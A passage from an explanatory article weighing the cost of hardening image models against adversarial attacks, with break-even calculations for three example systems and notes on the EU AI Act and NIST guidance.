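or 0.7 percentage points. In money, hardening prevents 70 false accounts and saves $140,000, which pays for 7,000 extra mistakes. At the 8.5 points that hardening costs on average on ImageNet, the bank would make about 85,000 extra mistakes and lose $1.7 million.

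The formula generalises a model from *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025), which assumes that a hardened model errs on attacked inputs only as often as on ordinary ones, so s = 1 − A + z. If both kinds of error are also equally harmful, the break-even loss of accuracy is z = p · A. For example, if the original model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacked, the hardened model must be at least 94.05% accurate. The assumption favours hardening, since the best models in the table above fail on 26% to 57% of attacked images.

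If only a share s₀ of attacks succeed on the ordinary system, 1 − s becomes s₀ − s, which can reduce the benefit to nothing. The cost of training also matters. Raff and colleagues put it at 100 to over 1,000 times that of an ordinary model. This cost may be small when divided over millions of inputs, but a firm that retrains every quarter pays it four times a year.

### Do most applications need a robust model?

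Raff and colleagues conclude that most organizations don't need to harden their models against adversarial attacks. They argue that attackers usually have an easier method, that attacks without full knowledge of the model succeed much less often, and that ordinary design changes can remove much of the risk. For the Shanghai tax fraud, they would have required registration in person and a cryptographic key. They do recommend hardening for governments, banks, and companies whose models other firms build into their products, and for any model that runs on customers' machines, where an attacker can take it apart.

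The probabilities in their grid of attacks come from their own judgement, and they treat white-box attacks as impractical. But many phone apps ship their models unprotected, and attackers can use public encoders to prepare images that work on commercial vision-language models. The claim is therefore worth testing on particular systems.

| System | Assumptions | Break-even accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|
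| Road-sign reader in a car | One sign in 10 million attacked; an attack costs 10 times an ordinary miss | 0.00007 points |
| Face check at a bank | One application in 10,000 perturbed; 100 times | 0.7 points |
| Filter for sexual images | One upload in 1,000 altered; 10 times | 0.7 points |

All three rows use s = 0.3. The filter's assumed rate of altered images is close to what Yuan and colleagues found on two Chinese platforms, but all the other assumptions are only illustrative.

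The claim clearly holds for the car. A hardened model that misread one extra sign in a million would do more harm than good. This calculation leaves out the possibility that someone publishes a pattern that works on every car of one model, which would suddenly raise p and hurt many people at once. A maker can prepare for that with a second source of information and a quick way to update its software, neither of which reduces accuracy.

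The bank is one of the exceptions that Raff and colleagues list, yet on these numbers it shouldn't harden its model either. Nearly all of its fraudsters use forged cards or injected video. If the bank closes those routes, some fraudsters will switch to perturbations, and it would take only a few to justify hardening. If hardening lowers accuracy by 8.5 points, it breaks even when about one application in 800 is perturbed. The bank should fix its document checks and file handling first, and use audits to track p.

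The filter faces more attacks than the other two, so it has the strongest case for hardening based on attack frequency. But its uploaders use visible noise, colour changes and objects that cover part of the picture, all of which can change an image more than standard adversarial training allows for. If hardening stopped only a tenth of these attacks, the break-even loss would fall to about 0.1 points. Training the filter on the alterations uploaders actually use is a better first step, followed by the same adaptive test as any other defence.

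Raff and colleagues are right that most systems don't need a robust model, provided that operators take this to mean they don't need one yet. They say that if a company improves only its other security, an adversarial attack will eventually become the easiest way in.

### What the law and the standards ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, poisoned data and poisoned models. The article doesn't set a perturbation budget or a minimum score. Backup plans and redundant parts count towards robustness, so an operator can meet part of the requirement outside the model.

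The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The list includes identifying people remotely by their faces, but excludes ordinary content filters and systems that only verify that someone is who they claim to be. Vehicles come under separate approval rules. Article 15 may therefore not apply directly to any of the three systems in the table.

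The US standards institute NIST published *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* (AI 100-2) in March 2025. It is voluntary and sets no pass mark. It classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It also discusses three defences against evasion and their limits: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. Its categories are a good template for the first step of a test.

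Buyers can ask for more than either document requires. A contract can oblige the supplier to state the perturbation budget, the accuracy with and without the defence, and the success rate of an adaptive attack on the version it delivers.
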